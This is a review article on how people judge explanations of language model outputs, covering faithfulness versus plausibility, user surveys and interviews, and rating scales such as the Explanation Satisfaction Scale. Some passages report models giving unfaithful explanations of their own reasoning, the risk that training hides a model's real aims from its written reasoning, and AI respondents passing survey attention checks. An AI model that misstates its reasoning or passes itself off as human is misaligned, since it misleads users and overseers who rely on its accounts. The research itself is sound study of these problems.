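# What people value in explanations of language model outputs, and how to measure it

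## Explanations of model outputs and the properties people ask of them

A language model is a computer program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a request. It often gives reasons along with its answer. An explanation of a model's output is any text or set of citations that a person receives as the reason for that output. People use explanations to decide whether to believe an answer and to look for mistakes in it.

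Researchers study what people want from explanations by surveying them, asking them to rate explanations, and recording which explanations they choose. These methods measure perceived value, which is how good people say an explanation is, or show they think it is through their choices. This may differ from how much the explanation helps them. An explanation can also convince readers and earn high ratings without describing how the model reached its answer.

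### Forms of explanation

Explanations are common in model output. In *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024) picked 200 instructions that they thought could benefit from an explanation and had three raters read the replies of OpenAI's GPT-4. On average, the raters found an explanation in 64% of the replies. Replies to requests for facts and lists nearly always included one, while replies to requests to correct grammar seldom did.

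A post-hoc explanation is written after the answer to justify it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) generated such explanations by giving a model a question and a predicted answer and asking it to explain, within 250 words, why the answer is correct. Any model could do this, even if it had not produced the answer. The prompt in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) links the explanation more closely to the answer by asking the model to copy a short answer from a given text and add one to three sentences on why it follows. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that even when a model explains its own earlier answer, it does so in a separate computation that takes the answer as input. That computation is not guaranteed to involve whatever led to the answer.

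A reasoning trace, which researchers often call a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, it can change the answer. In the affordable-housing experiment of *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), asking models for a reason before the answer changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the choices studied. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) separates the question of whether an explanation reflects the model's decision process, which applies to any explanation, from the question of whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, which applies only when the reasoning comes before the answer.

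Users of commercial models mostly see a summary of the trace, if they see anything. According to OpenAI's developer page *Reasoning models*, the company does not expose the raw trace but supplies a summary on request. Anthropic's *Thinking* describes a similar policy in which no setting returns the raw trace, a different model writes the summary, and developers using current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 receive a summary only if they ask for one. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, describes Google's summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". A summary may omit information that was in the trace, which may itself have omitted something that drove the answer.

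Finally, citations point to a passage as support for an answer or for one sentence of it. A reader can compare the passage with the sentence, but this doesn't show whether the passage influenced the sentence. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore measures the match and the influence separately.

### The properties

Studies of perceived value ask about a fairly stable set of properties, though under many names.

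| Property | Meaning | What it takes to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | How far a given source text supports the explanation's claims | The source text |
| Coherence | The steps follow from one another and do not contradict each other | The explanation alone |
| Completeness | The explanation contains every reason the answer needs | The question, the answer and the source |
| Correctness | The claims are true and the steps valid | Knowledge of the subject |
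| Conciseness | The explanation uses no more words than its reasons need | The explanation, and some idea of what the reader already knows |
| Plausibility | How believable the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true | Readers' judgements |
| Persuasiveness | How far the explanation moves a reader towards accepting the answer | A comparison of readers with and without it |
| Faithfulness | How accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's answer | Experiments on the model |

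Groundedness does not secure correctness, since the source may be wrong. Nor does coherence. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the case of someone who works out 0.5 + 0.5 × 10 as 11, because 0.5 + 0.5 is 1 and 1 + 10 is 11. A reader who has forgotten that multiplication comes before addition may well accept this. (The answer is 5.5.)

Completeness is a matter of degree. Most people would accept "cattle emit methane" as an explanation of why eating less beef helps the climate, although land use and deforestation matter too. People choose the causes they think are relevant and leave out what the listener already knows, so requiring an explanation to list every cause would soon make it too long. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses "completeness" in another sense, for an explanation that discloses all the critical causes of the model's conclusion. Completeness in that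 sense is part of faithfulness, and comparing the explanation with a source text cannot establish it.

Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may find a diagnosis full of technical terms convincing while a doctor notices its flawed reasoning. A plausibility score therefore means little without a description of the people who gave it.

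### One answer, four explanations

Take an invented notice at the door of a museum:

> City residents enter free from Monday to Friday. Visitors under 18 enter free every day. Everyone else pays 12 euros.

A resident aged 40 wants to bring her 10-year-old daughter on a Saturday, and asks a model what the two of them will pay. The model correctly answers 12 euros. Here are four explanations it might give.

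- Grounded but incomplete: "Visitors under 18 enter free every day, so your daughter pays nothing."
- Coherent but unsupported by the notice: "The museum sells a weekend family ticket for one adult and one child. Saturday is part of the weekend, and the ticket costs 12 euros."
- Persuasive and false: "The notice is clear on this. Residents pay half price at weekends, and the full price is 24 euros, so you pay exactly 12 and your daughter goes in free. The desk applies the discount automatically."
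- Faithful but hard to read: "res free iff Mon–Fri; Sat → off. D 10 <18 → 0. M 40, res off → else → 12. 12+0=12."

The mother can check most of this against the notice in a minute. The remark about under-18s is true but doesn't explain her own ticket. The notice mentions no family ticket. It gives the full price as 12 euros and has no half-price rule, so the confident explanation is wrong even though its arithmetic gives the right total. Finding out whether it would persuade anyone would take an experiment. With some patience, she can also decipher the shorthand and find it grounded, coherent and complete.

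The mother cannot find out whether the explanation is faithful. We called it faithful above because we assumed that engineers had traced the model's internal workings and found that it applied the three rules in this order. Suppose a different model picked 12 euros because that was the only price in the notice, then printed the same line of shorthand. Its explanation would be unfaithful, even though the wording and everything else the mother can check would be the same.

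*What Would Falsify It?* considers a case where researchers know that some feature of the input changed the answer, but the explanation never mentions that feature. The computation behind the explanation may have ignored the feature or used it without naming it. The text looks the same in both cases, so more transcripts would not settle which one happened.

### Plausibility and faithfulness as separate axes

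Herman (2017) drew this distinction before today's chatbots existed, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. The paper discusses simple models, such as decision trees, that stand in for complicated ones. A descriptive explanation matches the underlying model as closely as its format allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that match to suit the user, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. Herman worried that if users favour explanations that fit their expectations, the methods that cater to those expectations will do best in user studies and get published, and later researchers will imitate them.

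In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers must evaluate an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. Their main example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give her. They also argued that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

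An explanation can improve users' decisions without describing the model accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would accompany right answers, but every highlight would still misdescribe the model.

Two simple problems from Barez and colleagues cover all four combinations. One is to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, and the other is to add 36 and 59.

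| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "The hypotenuse is 13, so the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30", from a model whose answer depends on the 13 it wrote | "6 and 9 make 15, write 5 and carry 1", from a model that also used a remembered rough sum |
| Implausible | "I added something near 36 to something near 60, and did some exact addition as well", from that same model | "The hypotenuse is 16. Adding the hypotenuse of 13 to the other sides gives 30" |

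The wording in the table is illustrative, but the carrying example is real. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues recount, traced the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on this sum and found features resembling a lookup table working alongside features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the carrying method taught in schools, an explanation that a reader would probably prefer to an accurate account.

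Independence here means that one property does not guarantee the other, though the two can still rise together. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own decision, and counted an edit as faithful if the decision did change. Larger models made faithful edits more often and also chose evidence closer to what people would choose. But one style of prompt, which guided the model with a rationale, made the edits smaller and more human-like but less faithful. Measuring only how human-like the edits were would have missed this loss of faithfulness and made the prompt look like an improvement.

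### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Much of the literature uses "faithfulness" to mean groundedness. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that research on text generation has traditionally used the word to mean that the input supports the output, while research on reasoning uses it to ask whether an explanation reflects the process behind a prediction. *FaithLens* (2025), which detects "faithfulness hallucination", uses the first sense and requires that a document substantiate all the information in a claim. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), on clinical summaries, treats attribution, groundedness and faithfulness as three views of one signal.

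This usage does no harm when the aim is to catch invented statements in a summary, but it causes trouble when a reader assumes the word means the same thing elsewhere. A doctor can conclude from a high faithfulness score in a summarisation study that the summaries match the patients' records, but not that the reasons a model gives for a diagnosis are the ones that produced it. The museum's shorthand was fully grounded even when the model had merely picked out the only price. A model that ignored the notice and truthfully reported that it had answered from memory would be faithful but not grounded. A person with the source text can check groundedness, whereas checking faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

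Faithfulness is also distinct from correctness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a trace may reflect exactly what a model relied on and still be incorrect. Such an explanation is valuable to an engineer looking for the fault.

### Whether a useful explanation is enough

Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, and often it is not, so one response is to ask for another property as well. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that models' explanations of their own answers are highly plausible and of questionable faithfulness, but may still be highly actionable, meaning that they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They suggest that in medicine, a model could set out the evidence for and against each candidate diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would treat the text as an argument to weigh.

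Herrewijnen and colleagues' position contains a tension, because they also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon" and call actionability a complement to faithfulness, never a substitute. These claims fit the rest of their position only if the need for faithfulness depends on what the person is acting on. A doctor who checks the cited evidence against the patient needs the argument to be grounded and correct, and where the model got it matters less to her. A regulator who asks whether a model used a patient's ethnicity needs a faithful explanation, however good the argument is. The paper offers a position and suggests experiments, so others still need to measure whether actionable explanations improve decisions.

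Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, takes the stricter view that plausible reasons for a decision do not by themselves count as an explanation of it. For models that account for human decisions, the paper separates predicting a choice, generating a rationale for it, and explaining it. A model might, for example, predict which gambles people will take and attribute their choices to a dislike of losses. Readers might rate a second model's reasons just as plausible, even if it saw the choices first and then attached textbook psychology to them. Since plausibility ratings cannot distinguish the two, Wang thinks they justify crediting a model only with writing rationales.

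Barez and colleagues apply a similar standard to models' own outputs. They argue that a chain of thought does not suffice as an explanation until someone has verified that its steps influenced the answer. They examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought and estimated that 21.7% base a method or a safety argument on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. Among medical papers, the figure was 14 of 35. These numbers are rough because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

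Barez and colleagues respond to the objection that people rationalise too, yet we still listen to their reasons. They reply that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and licences, that training can push a model to leave its real aims out of the text, and that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's internals in ways they are not allowed to inspect a person's mind. They grant that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a correct diagnosis even when the model reached it by copying a similar case, but they fear that the same explanation would hide the copying when it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

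## Surveys and interviews: what people say they want

The most direct way to find out what people value in explanations is to ask them, either before or separately from having them score particular examples. There are several ways to ask, and each limits the answers people can give.

In an importance survey, people rate how much each property on a list matters. Researchers can then order the properties by average rating, or ask people to rank them directly. Ranking makes people choose between properties, whereas ratings let them call everything important. Neither method can show whether people want something missing from the list.

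People can express such wishes in interviews, though early prompts can influence what they say. For *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, an interviewer asked eight clinicians what information they would ideally want about an AI system, and eight AI experts what information they thought users should get. The interviewer waited until the end to discuss three examples of documentation with them.

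Researchers code interview transcripts by labelling each passage with its topic, grouping the labels into themes and counting how many people raised each theme. They can also code free written comments, but these often contain little to code. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) asked people to note, while chatting with an AI, where and why each response satisfied them or didn't. Depending on the topic, 69% to 76% of the reactions were plain approval, and at most 14% concerned the relevance of the content. These people were reacting to answers in general, but people who like an explanation may be just as unlikely to say which property made it good.

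All these methods are limited because what people say they want may not predict what they choose. They may name what they think they ought to want, or may not know what they would use.

### How importance changes with use

*Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with some experience of investing, before chatbots were in wide use. Each person read about an AI system that supports a decision, such as choosing investments or diagnosing an illness, and rated 12 criteria from "not important" to "very important" for each of several uses of an explanation. The crowd workers first practised on film recommendations, picking which of two explanations better showed each criterion.

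The table shows where five of the 12 criteria ranked, with both groups combined. "Complete" means the explanation covers everything the AI used.

| Use of the explanation | Faithful | Shows the AI's uncertainty | Easy to understand | Complete | Concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the system can do | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Making a decision with its help | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
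| Adjusting how it behaves | 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Learning about the subject | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Auditing the model | 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 |

Completeness changed rank the most from one use to another. Respondents ranked it near the bottom for getting to know a system or making a single decision, but third for an audit, where an omission could hide a fault. The experts also rated a sixth use, improving the model, and again put faithfulness first. Their ratings did not differ significantly by kind of application.

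Faithfulness had the highest average rating across all uses, at 4.31 out of 5, just ahead of openness about the explanation's own limits (4.27) and about the AI's uncertainty (4.20). With 67 respondents, gaps this small mean little. Crowd workers and experts disagreed more clearly about style. Crowd workers rated tailoring to their needs 3.88 and conciseness 2.98, their lowest rating, while experts rated them 3.14 and 3.45.

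The survey did not measure how much people want groundedness, or coherence in the sense of steps that follow from one another, because neither was on its list of criteria. The list did include "coherence", but there the word meant agreement with what the reader already knows. Liao and colleagues also caution that opinions gathered this way may not match people's behaviour.

### Fact-checkers, clinicians and students

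Fact-checkers ask for groundedness even without a list to choose from. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed 10 fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents for about an hour each. They asked each person to talk through a claim they had recently checked, the AI tools they had used, and what those tools should explain. The tools included chatbots and detectors of faked images and video.

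Eight of the 10 said an explanation must provide the sources behind a verdict. Nine wanted to be able to verify the tool's output, and nine talked about replicability, meaning that someone else can retrace the steps. An American journalist said she would still click through to every source to check that it said what the AI claimed. Eight wanted the tool to explain its uncertainty, and several found bare percentages useless. One Polish fact-checker said "70% sure" would only make him more sceptical, but he would love to hear the reason for the uncertainty, such as a key report coming from a scientist with several retracted papers.

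Coherence came up when the fact-checkers described their own articles. One said his team opens each article with a list of arguments that must lead to the verdict, and goes back to work on it if they don't. Warren and colleagues conclude that tools should not sacrifice this kind of detail for brevity. The wish for detail depended on the task, though. Most interviewees didn't care how a tool picked out claims worth checking, since a mistake at that stage does little harm.

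Warren and colleagues counted only three of the 10 interviewees as raising faithfulness, and opinions on it were mixed. Some would accept an explanation that was easy to pass on to readers even if the tool worked differently inside. Another worried about the tool "hallucinating the methodology". Nine wanted tools to explain their process in a fact-checker's terms: which posts the tool searched, with which keywords, and why it chose its evidence. A journalist can repeat such a search and judge the evidence even if the explanation is unfaithful, leaving out what drove the model's verdict.

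Clinicians often put speed first. *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025) surveyed clinicians about models that predict how patients will fare. In intensive care and surgery, they favoured explanations that present the key information quickly and clearly. The clinicians surveyed also responded well to explanations in ordinary sentences, although according to the paper these lacked grounded evidence.

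They also want to make the decision themselves. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* showed simulated AI recommendations to perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during operations. The perfusionists preferred a decision tree to a chart of probabilities or a what-if example, and one said the tree let them construct their own decision. German trainee doctors in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically worked out a diagnosis first and then asked a language model what they had missed. One said the model could inspire but not persuade them.

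*Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026) gave students two versions of AI feedback on an essay about their strategy for a quiz problem, one for novices and one for advanced learners. The students picked the version they preferred and ticked their reasons on a prepared list. In both rounds, with 1,074 and 1,160 participants, the most common reason was that the feedback helped them understand the concept, followed by a better explanation of their errors and a better match with their level of knowledge. These reasons describe what the feedback did for the students, so they don't show which features of the wording were responsible.

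### What people complain about

Researchers can also collect opinions that people post without being asked. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, dating from November 2022 to June 2025. A language model extracted the problems that users reported and sorted each into one of seven categories from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

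Explainability accounted for 1.23% of the reports, the smallest share of any category, while more than half concerned validity and reliability, which includes factual errors. Many users felt they needed explanations only when the stakes were high and they had to verify something. Some preferred less explanation. One guessed that the average user wants a summary instead of the full reasoning, and another liked ChatGPT better as a mystery.

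The low share shows that wrong answers provoke far more complaints than opaque ones, at least among people who discuss chatbots on Reddit, but not that these people place little value on explanations. Users complain about faults they notice, and someone convinced by a false explanation hasn't noticed the fault. The share also depends on how complaints were classified. A complaint about an invented citation concerns groundedness, but would probably count as a reliability problem. Some complaints about hidden reasoning may have gone under "accountable and transparent", which had an average share of 16.1% across the chatbots.

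The figure, roughly 400 of 32,300 reports, is also uncertain. The model's choice of heading matched Li and colleagues' own for 87% of 200 random entries. At that rate, the model would have misfiled about 4,000 reports overall, ten times the number under explainability. A sample of 200 would also contain only two or three reports about explainability, too few to measure how reliably the model identifies them.

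### Experts and lay people

Two 2024 studies look at how expertise affects these judgements. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) had 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists judge eight news items using a simulated AI system. One group saw only the system's truthfulness score. A second also saw highlighted passages and a readability grade, and a third saw the score with a written explanation. People wrote all the explanations, so the explanations represent what a good system might produce. Participants rated the system after using it, so their ratings are reactions to it rather than wants stated in advance.

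When shown only the score, journalists rated the system lower than crowdworkers did for usefulness, understandability and trust. Both groups found the system more useful when it included either kind of explanation. With written explanations, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, but only 10 journalists saw that version, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

The crowdworkers and journalists differed more in their performance. With the AI's help, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82%, while journalists' went from 88% to 89%, whichever version they saw. The journalists found explanations useful but did not become noticeably more accurate. The researchers had also deliberately made the system wrong about two items, and crowdworkers followed these wrong answers much more than journalists did.

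The other study, *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 15 AI experts about explanations of why a text counts as abusive. When asked what a good explanation would look like, eleven wanted it to match human reasoning, which meant being relevant, exhaustive, and logically and linguistically correct. Only three wanted it to match the model's reasoning. Logical errors were also the fault the experts reported most often in the explanations they read. One participant wanted an explanation to "be helpful to me and guide my own reasoning".

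This seems to conflict with the 2022 survey, in which experts put faithfulness first. The way of asking may account for much of the difference. Liao and colleagues' respondents could give faithfulness the top rating without rating anything else lower, and few people would call it unimportant for an explanation to be "truthful". When people describe a good explanation in their own words, as the abuse experts and the fact-checkers did, few mention faithfulness. People also use explanations for different purposes. An auditor needs to know about the model, while someone who wants to understand why a slur is offensive needs to know about the slur. Both samples are small, and no study has yet used both questions with the same people.

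### Where stated wants and behaviour diverge

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also measured how experts' opinions changed after reading real explanations. Beforehand, most of the experts expected written explanations to be highly useful. After they spent up to an hour reading explanations from four openly available models, their average ratings fell by 48% for usefulness and 64% for trustworthiness. Those models were small and are now well out of date, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones. But it does show that people who like the idea of an explanation may dislike the explanations they get.

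People who say they want good sources may not be more satisfied with well-sourced answers either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians' satisfaction with answers to complex medical questions did not correlate with the objective quality of the citations. The paper concludes that physicians should not be relied on to catch badly supported information.

Interviewers can ask people about such mismatches. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), researchers showed medical experts the results of an online study they had taken part in and asked why their reliability ratings of AI explanations did not fit the explanations they had written themselves, which followed similar patterns.

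Sometimes people cannot say what they want. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a team in Norway for 18 months as it built a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. This was an image model, but the team faced the same problem as anyone designing explanations. When the developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need, they got no useful answers, even with mock-ups. So the team gave the clinicians only the risk score and waited for questions.

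The clinicians didn't ask for an explanation of the first infant's score, because it agreed with their own view. For the second infant, the system was much more confident than they were, and one clinician asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. The team then built a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the stretches that raised the score and judge for themselves. The developers had expected requests for technical detail about how the model worked, and some later realised they had assumed that clinicians wanted the same things as developers. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge an earlier study that found interviews more efficient than surveys or focus groups for this purpose, but that study had not tried watching people at work.

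## Rating scales: writing the questions and checking the answers

Surveys and interviews show what people want from explanations in general. To find out what people think of a particular explanation, researchers usually show it to them and collect numerical ratings with a rating instrument, which is a set of statements or questions, each with a response scale. Even a badly written instrument produces numbers, so researchers have to check what the numbers measure and whether other raters would give similar ones.

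### Making the instrument

Suppose a researcher wants ratings of the four explanations of the museum's ticket price. She first chooses a property, such as groundedness, and then writes an item, a single statement or question that a rater can judge from what is on the screen. "The notice supports every statement in this explanation" works if the notice appears beside the explanation. "This explanation shows how the model reached its answer" doesn't work, because raters can't see that process.

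Some properties need a check that doesn't depend on raters. *HELM* (2026), a framework for evaluating recommendation systems built on language models, combines experts' five-point ratings with an automated check of an explanation's claims against the data on the recommended item. *HELM* calls the property "faithfulness", but the automated check tests groundedness.

An item should ask only one thing. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) had people rate whether a recommended film "is of high quality and fits my taste". Someone who admires horror films but dislikes watching them can't express both judgments in one rating. A single word can also be ambiguous. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) asked people whether they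 had understood an explanation's phrasing, mainly to identify those with poor English. The answers varied enough to suggest that people interpreted "understandable" differently.

The researcher then picks a response format. A five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement is common, while a scale with an even number of points removes the neutral middle and makes raters lean one way. Neither format suits a property that an explanation can have too much of. If the item is "This explanation has enough detail", an explanation with too much detail still gets the top score. Kamoda, Asai and colleagues (2025) instead had raters score the amount of information from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), with 0 as the ideal, in *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment*.

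Next, experts judge whether each item belongs, and a pilot study shows how ordinary raters handle the items. Pilots often reveal mundane problems. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) piloted versions of their study with 54 people before running it with 286. The pilots took longer than expected and drew some low-effort responses, so the researchers raised the pay, changed the explanations and added a five-question quiz on the instructions. Anyone who got a question wrong could not take part.

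Researchers also select raters by their record. Wardatzky and colleagues required at least 100 earlier submissions with a 98% approval rate, and a high-school education because the explanations were hard to read. Kamoda and colleagues used workers who had judged six explanations in an earlier project, and kept those whose judgements were close enough to the researchers' own. This and a further manual filter cut the pool from 700 to 201. Selecting raters who agree with the researchers removes careless people, but also careful people who disagree, so some of the agreement among the remaining raters comes from the selection.

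Showing the explanations in random order keeps fatigue and comparison with the previous explanation from always affecting the same one. Wardatzky and colleagues shuffled both the explanations and the items. They also included an attention check among the items for each explanation, and dropped 18 of the 234 participants for failing at least one check.

Passing an attention check no longer shows that a rater is human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 trials. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that language models threaten recruitment platforms' promise of "100% human" responses.

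Researchers dispute how often this happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), two of whom have worked for or advised the recruitment company Prolific, argue that Westwood overstates the threat. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Kamoda and colleagues found their raters on Mechanical Turk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outsiders cannot test. The flagged responses were poor and probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. When the study's researchers ran chatbots on the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure, so screening for careless answers would not catch them.

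### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale. After working with an AI system and receiving an explanation of it, people rate eight statements from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

| Statement, shortened | What it is about | What the rater cannot know |
|---|---|---|
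| 1. I understand how the tool works | The system | Whether this understanding is right |
| 2. The explanation is satisfying | The explanation | (The rater can answer this) |
| 3. It has enough detail | The explanation | (The rater can answer this, given a purpose) |
| 4. It seems complete | The explanation | What it leaves out |
| 5. It tells me how to use the tool | The system | Whether the advice works, before trying it |
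| 6. It is useful to my goals | The explanation | Whether it will help, without a real task |
| 7. It shows me how accurate the tool is | The system | How accurate the tool really is |
| 8. It lets me judge when to trust the tool | The system | Whether that trust would be well placed |

People can answer the fourth statement because the word "seems" makes it about their impression, not about what was actually left out. Statements 7 and 8 are harder to fix, because people learn how accurate a tool is from a record of its right and wrong answers, which an explanation rarely includes. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026), 20 people used the scale to rate charts of how a model's inputs affected its predictions or performance. Their median rating for statement 7 was 5, the maximum, although the charts were not a record of how often the model was right.

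Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) treats satisfaction and comprehension as separate goals, and a person can easily be satisfied without understanding.

The scale also does not fit language models well. Most of its statements concern an explanation of how a tool works, whereas a model usually gives reasons for an answer. The first statement would puzzle the mother at the museum, because the false story about half-price tickets is not about the model. She could still strongly agree that the story is satisfying, detailed, complete and useful. None of the statements covers groundedness or coherence.

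Researchers therefore adapt the wording. Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, translated the scale into German for 196 people. In their last statement, people rate whether the explanation lets them know how trustworthy the system is, instead of when to trust it. A system that is right 90% of the time may be trustworthy overall even if its users can't tell which answers to doubt, so evidence that the original wording works may not apply to the new one.

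That evidence was modest to begin with. Hoffman and colleagues gave a draft of nine statements to 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers, who marked each as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The usual way to summarise such answers is the content validity ratio. If *n* of *N* experts call an item essential, then

CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2)

When 8 of 10 experts call an item essential, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. It is 0 when exactly half do and −1 when none do. Hoffman and colleagues counted "useful" answers as well as "essential" ones, which makes the test easier to pass. If five of 10 experts call an item essential and three call it useful, the usual formula gives 0 and theirs gives 0.6. Even with the easier test, the averages for different groups of respondents ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, so at least one fell below the critical value they cite, 0.50.

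Many respondents were confused by the draft statement that the explanation contains irrelevant details, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped it. It was the only statement where agreeing meant the explanation was worse. Without it, statements 3 and 4 both raise the score for detail, but no statement directly lowers it for padding. Someone who agrees with every statement therefore gets the maximum score of 40.

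Hoffman and colleagues then had eight people rate good and bad explanations of things like cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Eight five-point items can total at most 40, so either the test used another version of the scale or the 42.75 is wrong. The bad explanations were sparse and included irrelevant details and errors, so the test could not show which of these faults raters had noticed.

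Silva and colleagues object that the scale is not designed for untrained people. Hoffman and colleagues did intend it for users, but experts judged the items. Silva and colleagues derived their own questionnaire for lay users. Its items fell into three groups, which they named transparency, usability and simulatability. Simulatability is how well someone who has read an explanation can predict the system's other answers. A questionnaire records whether people think they can predict those answers, but only a prediction test can show whether they are right.

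### Whether the items belong together

Adding eight ratings into one score makes sense only if the items have something in common. Cronbach's alpha measures this by comparing how much raters' totals vary with how much their answers to each item vary. For *M* items,

alpha = *M*/(*M* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here are four raters' answers to three items about one explanation:

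| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Rater 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Rater 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Rater 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
| Variance | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 11.67 |

The item variances add up to 5, so alpha is 3/2 × (1 − 5/11.67) = 0.86. If the items were unrelated, the variance of the totals would also be about 5, and alpha would be near 0. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.7. For the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86, Newen and colleagues 0.75, and Abarca and colleagues 0.74.

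A high alpha is weaker evidence than it looks. Alpha rises with the number of items, and 18 items that correlate with each other at only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.89. It also rises if some respondents agree with every item. Items can also correlate without measuring the intended property. Eight versions of a question about whether a text was pleasant to read would produce a high alpha but would not measure the text's groundedness.

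### The XAI Experience Quality scale

A conversation with a chatbot may contain several explanations, but most scales cover only one. Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues (2024) built a scale for the whole exchange in *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* ("XAI" means explainable AI). They collected 33 statements from four existing instruments, including the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, and wrote seven more about interaction. They then merged overlapping statements, which reduced the total from 40 to 32.

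Thirteen experts then looked at three sample exchanges and rated each statement's relevance and clarity. Wijekoon and colleagues calculated the share of experts who found each statement relevant, which is simpler than the content validity ratio. They relaxed the usual cut-off of 0.78 to keep four statements at 0.77 (10 of 13 experts) for further testing. This left 18 statements, seven of which they reworded. They accepted the average share, 0.88, as comparable to the recommended 0.90.

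In the pilot, 238 people each viewed one exchange and rated the 18 statements from 1 to 5. Of these, 138 saw a chatbot recommending university courses and 100 saw a system handling welfare applications. Some saw a good version of the exchange, while others saw one whose explanations were less varied, did not match the user's questions or knowledge, and did little to encourage engagement.

The good versions averaged 71 points out of 90 and the bad ones 58. Wijekoon and colleagues reported this difference as 1.76 standard deviations. A difference that large would let a program sort people into the two groups from their total scores with about 81% accuracy, but the program they trained on the ratings was only 63% accurate, which suggests a smaller difference. Alpha was 0.96. When 35 of the students rated the same exchange again four weeks later, their two scores correlated at 0.76.

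These results support the scale as a measure of general impressions. They are less convincing for particular statements, because participants watched videos and imagined being the user. One statement is that the experience helped to complete the intended task, but they had no task of their own.

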